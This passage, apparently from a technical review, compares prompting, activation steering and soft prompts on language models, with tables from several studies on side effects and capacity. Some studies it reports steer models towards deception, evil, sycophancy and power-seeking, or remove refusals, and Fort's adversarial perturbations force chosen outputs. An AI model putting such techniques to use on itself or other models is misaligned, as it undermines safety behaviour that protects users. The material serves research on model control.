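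Intervening through the prompt doesn't guarantee low damage, because methods on the same surface can differ as much as methods on different surfaces. The fixed one-line prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, has more than three times the tailored prompt's ratio on the 2B model and ten times on the 9B model.

The ratio is unreliable for comparing these methods because it treats damage as proportional to strength, and the methods ran at different strengths. If a method's damage were 0.2 times the square of its strength, its ratio would be 0.1 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.26 at 1.3. A-PSR ran at a higher strength than the tailored prompt, so the table may exaggerate the gap between them. Some comparisons don't need the ratio. On both models, the difference-of-means vector was weaker than the tailored prompt and lost more relevance, and full fine-tuning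 was weaker than A-PSR and also lost more relevance.

The full fine-tuning results cover only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B one, against 50 for the other methods. The ratio leaves out nine kinds of damage besides fluency, and this omission favours A-PSR. Both models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may respond differently. Every concept comes from a list of short written descriptions, which suits prompting. A behaviour that people can recognise but not easily describe would be a harder test for prompting.

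### The same interventions in other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping each method's setting fixed. The table compares English with the average of the other four languages on the 2B model. HyperSteer is one of the two methods that generate an intervention from a description.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
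|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Strength mostly carried over from English to the other languages, although full fine-tuning lost a quarter of its effect. Damage tended to be greater outside English. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. A fixed vector makes the same shift at its layer in any language, which may be why its strength carries over, but that shift may do more damage in languages the model handles less reliably.

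The tailored prompt kept all of its AxBench-style gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B model. A-PSR kept 92% and 96%, so prompting had no clear advantage over A-PSR on the larger model. The difference-of-means vector kept only 46% on the smaller model but 88% on the larger. An operator who checks the side effects of steering only in English could underestimate them, especially on a small model.

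### Traits, facts and formats

AxBench and SteerScope both test whether a model brings up a topic, and steering may do better with other targets. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting against a single steering vector on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the intended behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
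|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A model imitating Marie Curie needs different facts about her for different questions. A prompt can name her and let the model retrieve the relevant facts, but a fixed vector adds the same numbers whatever the question.

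Even where steering matched prompting on the trait, it did more damage overall. The average relevance of answers was 44.0 under steering and about 79 to 82 under prompting. The steering average includes trials with large multipliers, where Bas and Novak found that relevance approached zero, so a carefully chosen setting should do better than 44.

*Steer Like the LLM* makes a fairer comparison for traits by adjusting A-PSR on each of three models until its answers are as coherent as those from a prompt. It then compares how strongly the two methods' answers show evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A-PSR scored 92.5 against prompting's 91.5 on Llama 3.2 3B, 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 83.9 against 71.6 on Qwen2.5 7B. A-PSR imitates prompts but can outdo them, partly because it trains only on answers in which the prompt worked. These tests measure coherence but not knowledge,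 mathematics or safety, so they don't contradict SteerScope.

Prompting did better than A-PSR on format instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best version of A-PSR. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "multiple sections" can't convey. On three smaller models the two methods were within about four points.

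### Using a prompt and a vector together

Operators can combine prompting and steering. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested each method alone and both together on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and tried to control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They computed each difference-of-means steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts.

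On the smallest Llama model, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 under a neutral prompt. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with a multiplier of 1 and to 0.79 with a multiplier of 2. On larger models, prompting matched steering, and prompting hardly affected summary quality on any model. Sentiment and readability are broad properties of a text, which may be why simple vectors worked so much better here than on SteerScope's specific concepts.

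Multipliers above 2 substantially damaged the summaries. At first the models invented facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher settings they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models withstood stronger steering before this happened.

Combining prompting with steering reduced the multiplier needed. On Gemma 3 12B, a matching prompt and a multiplier of 0.5 shifted sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a multiplier of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination offers the best trade-off at moderate settings. They also found that it did more damage than steering alone at the same multiplier, for example when they steered a small Qwen model towards a topic. The more important comparison is how much damage each method does for the same effect, which their plots of quality against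 the multiplier don't show directly.

The results on format instructions in *Steer Like the LLM* also favour combining prompting with steering. Adding a single-layer steering method to the prompt raised compliance on all four models, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by six points out of 100 on Mistral and by 0.2 on Gemma.

Steering can also help less when the prompt is already good. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) applies steering to text generation in languages with little available data. The same steering settings gave smaller improvements when the prompt included examples than when it had none.

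### When prompting is not enough

Efficiency is a weak argument for steering. *On representation steering* points out that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds very little computation to a conversation of several thousand tokens. Vectors and adapters require extra files and engineering, and most also need training data. In SteerScope, LoRA trained on 24 labelled examples per concept instead of the full 144 improved the AxBench-style score on the 9B model by only 0.09. A-PSR improved it by 0.91 with the same number of examples, and the tailored prompt, which needs none, improved it by 1.06.

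A better argument for steering is that it can resist users' attempts to override it. Users can try to override a model's instructions with their own messages, and *On representation steering* reports that a trained steering method called RePS withstood attacks that defeated prompting. In those tests, the model had to suppress a concept. The AxBench and SteerScope rankings reveal little about this use because they are based on how well the model expresses a concept.

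Steering also has an adjustable multiplier, which a written prompt lacks. An operator can raise the multiplier gradually and stop when the effect is strong enough, but its useful range is limited. Bas and Novak found that for most behaviours the trait grew stronger up to a moderate multiplier and then faded as the text deteriorated.

Steering can also produce internal states that prompts may never produce. A 100-token prompt in Qwen3-8B carries about 1,700 bits, while one residual-stream vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* establishes a formal separation between what steering and prompting can do, and cautions against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. Even if no prompt can produce a particular internal state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour, because different internal states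 can lead to the same text.

In SteerScope, the blunt one-line prompt was the strongest intervention on the 9B model at the selected settings, with a concept gain of 1.45, slightly ahead of A-PSR's 1.41. But it lost 0.51 points of relevance, while A-PSR lost only 0.20. The tailored prompt had a concept gain of 1.08 and lost 0.04 points of relevance. Yang and colleagues tested no prompts between these two in insistence, so we don't know whether a carefully worded prompt could match A-PSR's concept gain with as little loss of relevance.

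Some of steering's damage may also be avoidable. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span, beginning at the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous steering with less harm to general abilities, and in some settings the trade-off was better than with prompting. The brief steering also affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning.

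The evidence favours starting with a carefully written prompt when the behaviour is easy to describe and the model is trained to follow instructions. Steering is worth trying when the prompt is too weak, when users have reason to override it, or when the target is a broad trait that needs fine adjustment. Keeping the prompt while steering allows a smaller steering multiplier.

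## What else changes when activations are pushed?

Lowering the steering multiplier reduces some side effects more than others. A large enough multiplier makes the model write badly on every topic, while a smaller one can keep the writing fluent but still change behaviours that nobody meant to change, such as how readily the model expresses uncertainty.

### Preference and utility at different doses

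Xu and colleagues put their scores for preference and competence, which they call utility, on the same log-odds scale. If the model gives the ready-made answer that shows the target concept a probability of P₊, and the opposite answer P₋, then

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

For example, probabilities of 3% and 1% give a preference of log 3, or 1.10, and a utility of log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities in practice.)

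Xu and colleagues varied the multiplier m on steering vectors, LoRAs and local weight updates at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. The targets were psychopathic answers to a personality test, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench. With all three interventions, preference typically rose in a straight line while m was small, then bent, then flattened out. Utility stayed near its maximum only in a narrow range around m = 0, fell as m moved further from 0 in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

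Their explanation starts from the idea that training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of the space, the *manifold*, and that later layers work reliably only on activations in or near it. Moving along the concept direction raises preference. But a straight line eventually leaves the region, and the later layers then handle the *off-manifold* activation badly. Xu and colleagues describe this loss with a validity factor D, which is at most 1:

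D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β′·D(m) + b′

Here m₀ is the multiplier at which the line passes closest to the manifold, L and p set how quickly validity decays, and α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. The other letters are constants. Utility has no αm term because the paper assumes the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to whatever direction represents competence.

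The table shows made-up values with m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½, α = 1 and β′ = 5, and the other constants set to zero.

| Multiplier m | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 1.21 |

The first step, from m = 0 to 1, raises preference by 0.89 and lowers utility by 0.53. The last, from 4 to 8, raises preference by only 0.15 and lowers utility by about 1.0. With a faster decay (p = 1), preference would peak at m = 2 and then fall, so pushing harder would reduce control as well as competence.

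These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this supports the manifold explanation less than the high R² suggests. The preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers, because D has separate constants for positive and negative m, and the curves it fits are smooth. Xu and colleagues also refitted the formulas on their test questions instead of predicting those curves in advance. They infer validity from the curves and don't measure how far an activation is from the manifold. The fits show that control and damage follow a regular pattern, but another cause of damage that grows with m could produce the same pattern.

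### Are preference and utility independent?

The two scores are based on the assumption that the probability of each answer is the product of a shared competence and a separate preference. Any two probabilities can be rewritten as a total and a ratio, so this split is always mathematically possible, but the total may not measure competence.

A change in preference can change the utility score whenever one test answer is more typical of its kind than the other, even if the model writes as well as before. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a glowing or a scathing review. The glowing test answer makes up 2% of its glowing reviews, and the scathing test answer makes up 6% of its scathing ones, so their probabilities are 1% and 3%, for a total of 4%. If steering makes nearly every review glowing and changes nothing else, the probabilities become 2% and nearly zero, and the utility log-odds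 falls from −3.18 to −3.89. If the glowing answer had been the more typical one, utility would have risen.

Xu and colleagues also found that a slight push in one direction or the other sometimes increased utility. They suggest that the unsteered activation may not sit exactly on the manifold, but leakage of this kind could also explain the increase.

The paper applies its analysis in a training objective called SPLIT, which keeps both answers probable, to protect utility, and adds a penalty only while the preference gap is below a chosen margin. On Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on AxBench's combined measure as a steering vector, 1.64 as a LoRA and 1.62 as a local weight update, while an untrained difference-of-means vector scored 1.06. On Gemma, then, the choice of objective mattered much more than the type of intervention. On Qwen, the local weight update trailed the other two, at 1.43.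 Small differences mean little, because the test used only eight questions for each of ten concepts. All three interventions acted at the same depth.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examines side effects at doses where the text is still good. Side effects would mostly disappear at these doses if leaving the manifold were their only cause. The paper lists 67 behaviours, from coding habits and empathy to refusal strictness, and measures how steering each one changes all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

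For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector and kept it only if it reliably changed that behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors on the three models. They then found the widest range of multipliers, positive and negative, over which the text did not become too repetitive and its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, rose by at most 20%. Within that range they tried five strengths on 96 prompts, with four samples each, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in what they call a cross-effect matrix is the slope of one behaviour's score against one vector's multiplier, times the width of that vector's range.

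Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Most of the significant effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range, or about half that when measured from the unsteered model. Some were much larger. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for taking initiative by 1.09 points across the range. Random directions hardly changed the scores even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the activations isn't enough by itself to cause these effects.

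Many of the side effects follow a single pattern, which runs from elaboration to terseness and accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering that increases initiative also tends to bring more examples and step-by-step help, and fewer short, punchy answers. Removing the judge's usual response to length left the pattern in place, so it doesn't seem to come simply from the judge rewarding long answers. On unsteered text, the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so steering seems to create the link between these traits, or at least to strengthen it greatly.

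An operator could therefore check first for a change in elaboration, the most likely side effect. But that check would miss a lot, because between 43% and 50% of the significant effects are mostly due to something else, including most of the effects on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

The scores warrant some caution because a human rater, one of the paper's authors, reached the study's own standard of agreement on only four of fifteen behaviours. A second judge model did rank the answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93.

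### Forecasting a side effect

Before deploying a steering vector, people often check whether it points in a similar direction to the vector for a behaviour they want to protect. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. This measure is the same whichever vector comes first, but side effects depend on which vector is used for steering. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

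Ong and colleagues avoid the symmetry by representing each behaviour in two ways. A steering vector v causes the behaviour, and a probe r, a linear formula trained on ordinary text, detects it in the activations a few layers later. A matrix W, also trained on unsteered text, estimates how a shift at the steering layer will change activations at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering A on behaviour B is the dot product of Wv_A and r_B.

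In two dimensions, let W leave vectors unchanged and take v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each steering vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but steering A also raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which would predict no effect either way.

Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But raw cosine similarity, judged on its own top tenth, got 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Cosine similarity can't be a perfect check, because it is symmetric and must get one of the two effects wrong in every opposite-signed pair. It could still be a fairly good one,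 because if such pairs are 18% to 26% of the total, the best possible symmetric rule would get 87% to 91% of the signs right.

The new method has a stronger advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new steering vector. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector. But it is poor at finding the biggest effects. The top tenth of its rankings contained only 18% to 23% of them, and predictions based only on which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering did better. A predicted side effect is therefore a good reason to run a test, but testing is still needed when the method predicts none. Low cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction, a popular safety check, is not a good reason to skip testing either, because cosine similarity had no positive correlation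 with the measured effect on refusal.

### Side effects on safety

Ong and colleagues mostly steered towards ordinary assistant behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered safety behaviours and used established tests instead of a single judge. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards answering harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less social bias. They then measured the change on the other tests in a collection of 17 datasets.

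Their summary of side effects, *entanglement*, is the root mean square of the changes:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If one score rises by ten points and another falls by ten, the entanglement is ten, so gains and losses don't cancel out the way they can in SteerScope's composite.

All three kinds of steering had their largest side effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and on moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores barely moved, with entanglement below 2%, so an operator who checked only exam questions would have missed most of the changes. The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering models away from contradicting the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Removing refusals made Llama much worse on tests of explicit bias and everyday morality,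 but had almost no such effect on Qwen.

No method was best for everything. For harmful requests, the two methods that remove a direction from the activations had the best ratios of effectiveness to entanglement, between 4.5 and 9.4, while the three that add a vector never got above 0.9. The methods also differ in how they compute the direction and which tokens they change, so the gap may not be due to removing rather than adding. For bias, one of the adding methods had the best ratio on Gemma and Qwen, although no method reduced bias by much. For hallucination, the best ratio was 1.71 and several were negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so in those cases steering made hallucination worse.

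Fine-tuning a pretrained model into an assistant may cause part of the difficulty. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not reveal this problem. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so a vector meant to change one behaviour also affects others. If so, a vector tested on a pretrained model may be much less precise on the assistant built from it.

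### Does a weaker push help?

A weaker push should greatly reduce off-manifold damage. When m₀ is zero and m is small, D(m) is approximately 1 − pm²/L, so halving the multiplier cuts the damage to about a quarter. In the made-up example, reducing m from 1 to 0.5 cuts the utility loss from 0.53 to 0.15 but also lowers preference from 0.89 to 0.49.

The side effects in the cross-effect matrix, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the multiplier within the range where text stayed fluent, as the intended effect did. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found only a little. Halving the multiplier therefore roughly halves both effects and leaves their ratio about the same. Yang and colleagues found that reversing a weak steering vector could turn a small gain in knowledge into a loss, which also fits a proportional side effect.

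Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested the point more directly, with interventions that remove part of an activation instead of adding a vector. They took five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as harmful, sexual or deceptive ones, and found two directions that captured most of the variation within each category. They then removed one category's two directions, B, from the activation h:

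new h = h − αBBᵀh

With α = 1 this removes them completely. The outcome was the change in the model's refusal margin, log P(refuse) − log P(comply).

On Llama 3 8B, removing a category's own directions changed its margin by an average of 4.06 and the margins of the other four categories by 3.71. The figures were 5.03 and 4.73 on Gemma 2 9B, and 3.11 and 2.99 on Mistral 7B. Removing random pairs of directions had effects at least 147 times smaller. When Sharma and colleagues lowered α in steps from 1 to 0.1 for one pair of categories at one layer, the intended effect and the largest effect on another category both shrank, but they remained comparable in size at every strength.

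The number of directions removed mattered more than the strength. At one layer of Gemma, removing one direction changed the target category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1, so the third direction added only side effects. In this case, an intervention with fewer free parameters was weaker but more selective.

The spillover may be larger in this study than it might be elsewhere, for two reasons. All five categories involve the same decision, whether to refuse, so some spillover between them is natural. The directions that Sharma and colleagues removed also still included the shared refuse-or-comply signal, which they had filtered out when measuring how much the categories overlapped. Greater overlap was only weakly correlated with larger side effects (pooled correlation 0.24). Side effects tended to be larger when the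 removed directions also lay close to the refusal decision, which may explain why the effects between some categories were stronger in one direction. Mistral followed this pattern less clearly than the other two models.

### Different strengths for different tokens

If lowering the strength everywhere doesn't improve the ratio, an operator can try steering at fewer tokens, as a prompt in effect does. *Steer Like the LLM* measures how a prompt changes the activations of each token in an answer and finds large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others. With a prompt for sycophancy, for example, the largest shifts came at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering.

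The paper's token-specific method keeps one steering vector z per layer but computes its strength from the activation h at each token:

new h = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

The trained vector w and number c determine which tokens to steer, and a token gets no push if w·h + c is negative. The operator still sets the overall strength α. The table compares this method with steering at a fixed strength on the test of evil, sycophancy and hallucination, again with answers as coherent as those from a prompt. All the methods had the same training objective. The last column is A-PSR.

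| Model | One layer, fixed | One layer, token-specific | All layers, fixed | All layers, token-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

Choosing which tokens to push gained 9 to 25 points when the push was applied at one layer, but little when it was applied at all layers, where it lowered the score on one model. This is probably because later layers can adjust a uniform push. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding a fixed vector at one layer at first left the activations further from those a prompt would produce than unaltered activations were. Some layers later they were closer, and the shifts had begun to show the uneven pattern that a prompt causes.

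Token-specific strength at a single layer helped much more with format instructions, raising compliance from 11–19% with a fixed strength to 55–66%, while coherence fell by one to five points. An earlier method, which raises each token to the same level of the target direction, reached only 20–39%. Varying the strength is therefore not enough by itself, although the earlier method also differed in using an untrained vector.

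When every layer was steered, token-specific strength again had mixed results on format instructions. It improved compliance on three of the four models, including a rise from 50% to 72% on Gemma 2 9B, though coherence there dropped by 12 points. On Mistral 7B, compliance fell from 69% to 61%. Token-specific strength helps most when the intervention is otherwise crude. On AxBench concepts, the best single-layer versions on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.903 with a fixed strength and 0.900 with a token-specific one.

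### Steering briefly

Prefix Steering, the brief steering that Zhu and Zhu tested, can change just one token. That token can keep influencing the answer because later tokens can attend to it. The first words of the answer also become part of the context, so an answer that starts formally is likely to continue formally.

The approach was tested with ordinary vector addition and with COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length. The approach often had a better trade-off than ordinary continuous steering and was competitive with continuous methods that adjust their strength as they go.

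Steering more tokens can partly substitute for steering more strongly, and vice versa. Suppose 4% of a later token's attention goes to each of five earlier tokens. If those percentages stay fixed, shifting all five values by 1 moves the attention average by 0.2, and so does shifting one value by 5. The equivalence is only approximate because steering also changes how much attention each token receives.

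The success of brief steering complicates the off-manifold account because it suggests that damage depends on how many tokens are disturbed, as well as on how far the worst activation moves. If only that distance mattered, one large push would do more damage than five small ones. A single odd activation at the start may do little harm if the model computes every later token without interference.

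### Steering only some requests

Another way to limit side effects is *conditional steering*, which adds the steering only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the requests it is meant for. Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two alternatives. In their standard setting, they rejected any steering direction that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. In the other, they dropped this filter. Without the filter, steering was at least as effective for harmful requests and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

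For harmful requests, conditional steering without the filter was as effective on all three models as unconditional steering without it, and its entanglement was close to that of the standard setting. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than both alternatives, with slightly more entanglement. It did poorly on bias. Siu and colleagues think this is because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions they used to set the threshold, so the steering switched on too often.

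Even when the condition works, it controls only which requests are steered. When Llama 3.1 8B was conditionally steered to reduce hallucination, it still answered harmful requests more often, showed far more explicit bias and did worse on moral questions.

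## What can learned input embeddings do that ordinary words cannot?

Training can set every number in a soft prompt's input vectors, whereas a written prompt can only use the fixed vectors assigned to the vocabulary's tokens.

### How gradient descent finds a soft prompt

An engineer starts with a few vectors S, which can be random or copied from real words, and a set of requests x with the answers y that she wants. She places S next to each request, runs the model and computes

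loss(S) = −Σ log P(yₙ | S, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all tokens of all the answers. The loss falls as the model gives the wanted answers more probability. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes in a neural network, shows how the loss would respond to a small increase in each number in S. The software then takes a small step downhill:

new S = S − η · ∂loss/∂S

If a number has a slope of −2 and the step size η is 0.1, the number rises by 0.2. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in the same way, but here they stay frozen.

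Gradient descent can't search over words directly, because there are no intermediate values between vocabulary entries. Trying every prompt is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 65,536 allows 2⁹⁶ prompts of six tokens. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared token prompts with learned embeddings in a setting small enough to test every token prompt. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then looked for a prefix that would make it predict flips of a coin known to land heads 20% of the time. With only two symbols, there are 64 prefixes of six tokens. None of them gave optimal predictions, but a soft prompt of six learned vectors did.

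Six flips are weak evidence of a coin's bias. After one head and five tails, an ideal predictor that started with all biases equally likely puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%. It then revises that estimate after each new flip. The trained vectors put the network into a state that no short run of real flips produces.

### How much of a vector becomes control

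A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits, has room for 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so it could in principle specify 4,096 such tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this capacity a model can use. For each text, they trained a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce it. Llama 3.1 8B, which has vectors of this size, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a novel but only 792 tokens of random words, because it can predict much of a novel unaided. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by a similar amount for novels (4,866 bits) and random words (4,541 bits), roughly 7% of what the vector can store.

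One reason for the loss is that many of the distinct vectors a computer can store produce the same output, so they add to storage capacity but not to control. A tiny change to one of a vector's 4,096 numbers rarely changes which token is most probable. Larger differences can be redundant too. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that training from the same starting point with different step sizes led to equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly perpendicular.

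The frozen network also limits what a vector can control. Kuratov and colleagues found capacities from 128 to 512 tokens among five models with about a billion parameters and the same vector size. When Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them, capacity rose with the number of layers kept.

Part of the shortfall may come from the search for the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues changed how they parameterised it, the average rose from 1,438 tokens to 1,697 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2, a small model. The measured capacities are therefore lower bounds.

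### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had already measured this kind of control. He added trained perturbations to the vectors at the first *a* positions of a random text, to force the model to continue with a particular random sequence. The longest sequence he could force in half of the attempts was

t = κa,

where κ depends on the model. Fort calls these activation attacks, but he made the changes directly after the embedding layer, so they are changes to input embeddings in the sense used here.

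If a vector of d 16-bit numbers fixes κ output tokens from a vocabulary of V, each bit of output takes 16d/(κ log₂V) bits of input. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, d is 512 and κ is 24.2. One vector holds 8,192 bits and fixes 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or about 378 bits, so each output bit takes 21.7 input bits. This ratio ranged from 15 to 25 across five Pythia models and from 27 to 49 across three other models.

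Fort also replaced whole tokens in Pythia-70M, and needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. Changing tokens therefore took about 8 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 22 for changing vectors. Fort considers these figures close given how different the two attacks are, but tokens were 2.6 times as efficient. The figures would be equal if only about 6 of the 16 bits in each of a vector's numbers affected the model. A better search could also lower both figures, since Fort chose tokens greedily, one at a time, and stopped training the vectors after 300 steps.

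Kuratov and colleagues later confirmed that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of trained vectors. Llama 3.2 1B fell somewhat short of proportional growth, with a capacity of 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

| Model | Bits stored in one vector | Reduction in uncertainty, bits | Input bits per bit of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 501 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
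| Llama 3.2 1B | 32,768 | 2,265 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 | 4,541 | 14.4 |

The last column isn't strictly comparable with Fort's figures, because he counted every forced token at its full 15.6 bits. Still, it suggests that the number of input bits needed to control one output bit is usually in the tens but varies by model family, and that Fort's range of 16 to 25 doesn't hold for all of them.

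Fort's law covers forcing one exact continuation of one text. When he required the same perturbation to force different continuations of several texts, the achievable length fell in proportion to the number of texts. A useful soft prompt has to work on unseen requests, and the ability to force long continuations of known texts doesn't guarantee that.

### What a crammed vector does to the model

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones. Tarasov and colleagues found that three Llama models met this standard but matched less than 1% of the text when they had to continue from their own output, because almost all their errors fell on the first two tokens. Training on one more token at a time, and adding the next only after the model reproduced the text so far perfectly, solved this problem. The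 average of 1,438 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B comes from this stricter method.

Even a vector that reproduced its text perfectly did not work as a summary of it. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors in front of multiple-choice questions and kept the original text in the prompt, accuracy fell moderately but consistently. When the model had to write out its answers, it lost almost all of its ability.

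Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's ability, but blocking it in the late layers, where the vector attracted the most attention, made little difference. The damage therefore begins early, and the heavy attention later on, including 20–60% of the attention in the middle layers, results from that damage.

### Behaviour that a prefix cannot produce

Genewein and colleagues also tested their coin-flip model on a task that no prefix they tried could make it solve. Each sequence came from one of two coins, with 20% or 80% heads, and the model had to infer which. After five heads in a row, the ideal probability of another head is almost exactly 80%, but the original model, which allows for every bias, gives (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%.

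A prefix of real flips can't correct this. The model starts with all biases equally likely, and each flip narrows its distribution over biases around a single peak, whereas the task requires two peaks, at 20% and 80%. A prefix of three heads and three tails only concentrates the distribution around a fair coin. After five further heads, the model would predict heads with probability 9/13, or 69%.

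This proof covers an ideal predictor and prefixes made of real tokens. The evidence on soft prompts comes from experiments, in which prompts of 6 and 25 vectors improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum. LoRA and full fine-tuning of the transformer both reached it.

The limit depends on what the model learned in training. If the original model had been trained only on the two coins, a balanced prefix would leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also show that a prompt could bring a predictor trained on all computable patterns close to any computable target, although the prompt might have to be very long. Large language models have learned from such varied text that it is hard to say which targets a prefix cannot reach. The coin experiment shows that such targets can exist, but not that a given business or safety requirement is one of them.

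### Can a prefix redirect attention?

Another proposed limit comes from the arithmetic of attention. If the prefix takes a share α of a token's attention, the attention head's output becomes

(1 − α) · original output + α · average of the prefix's values.

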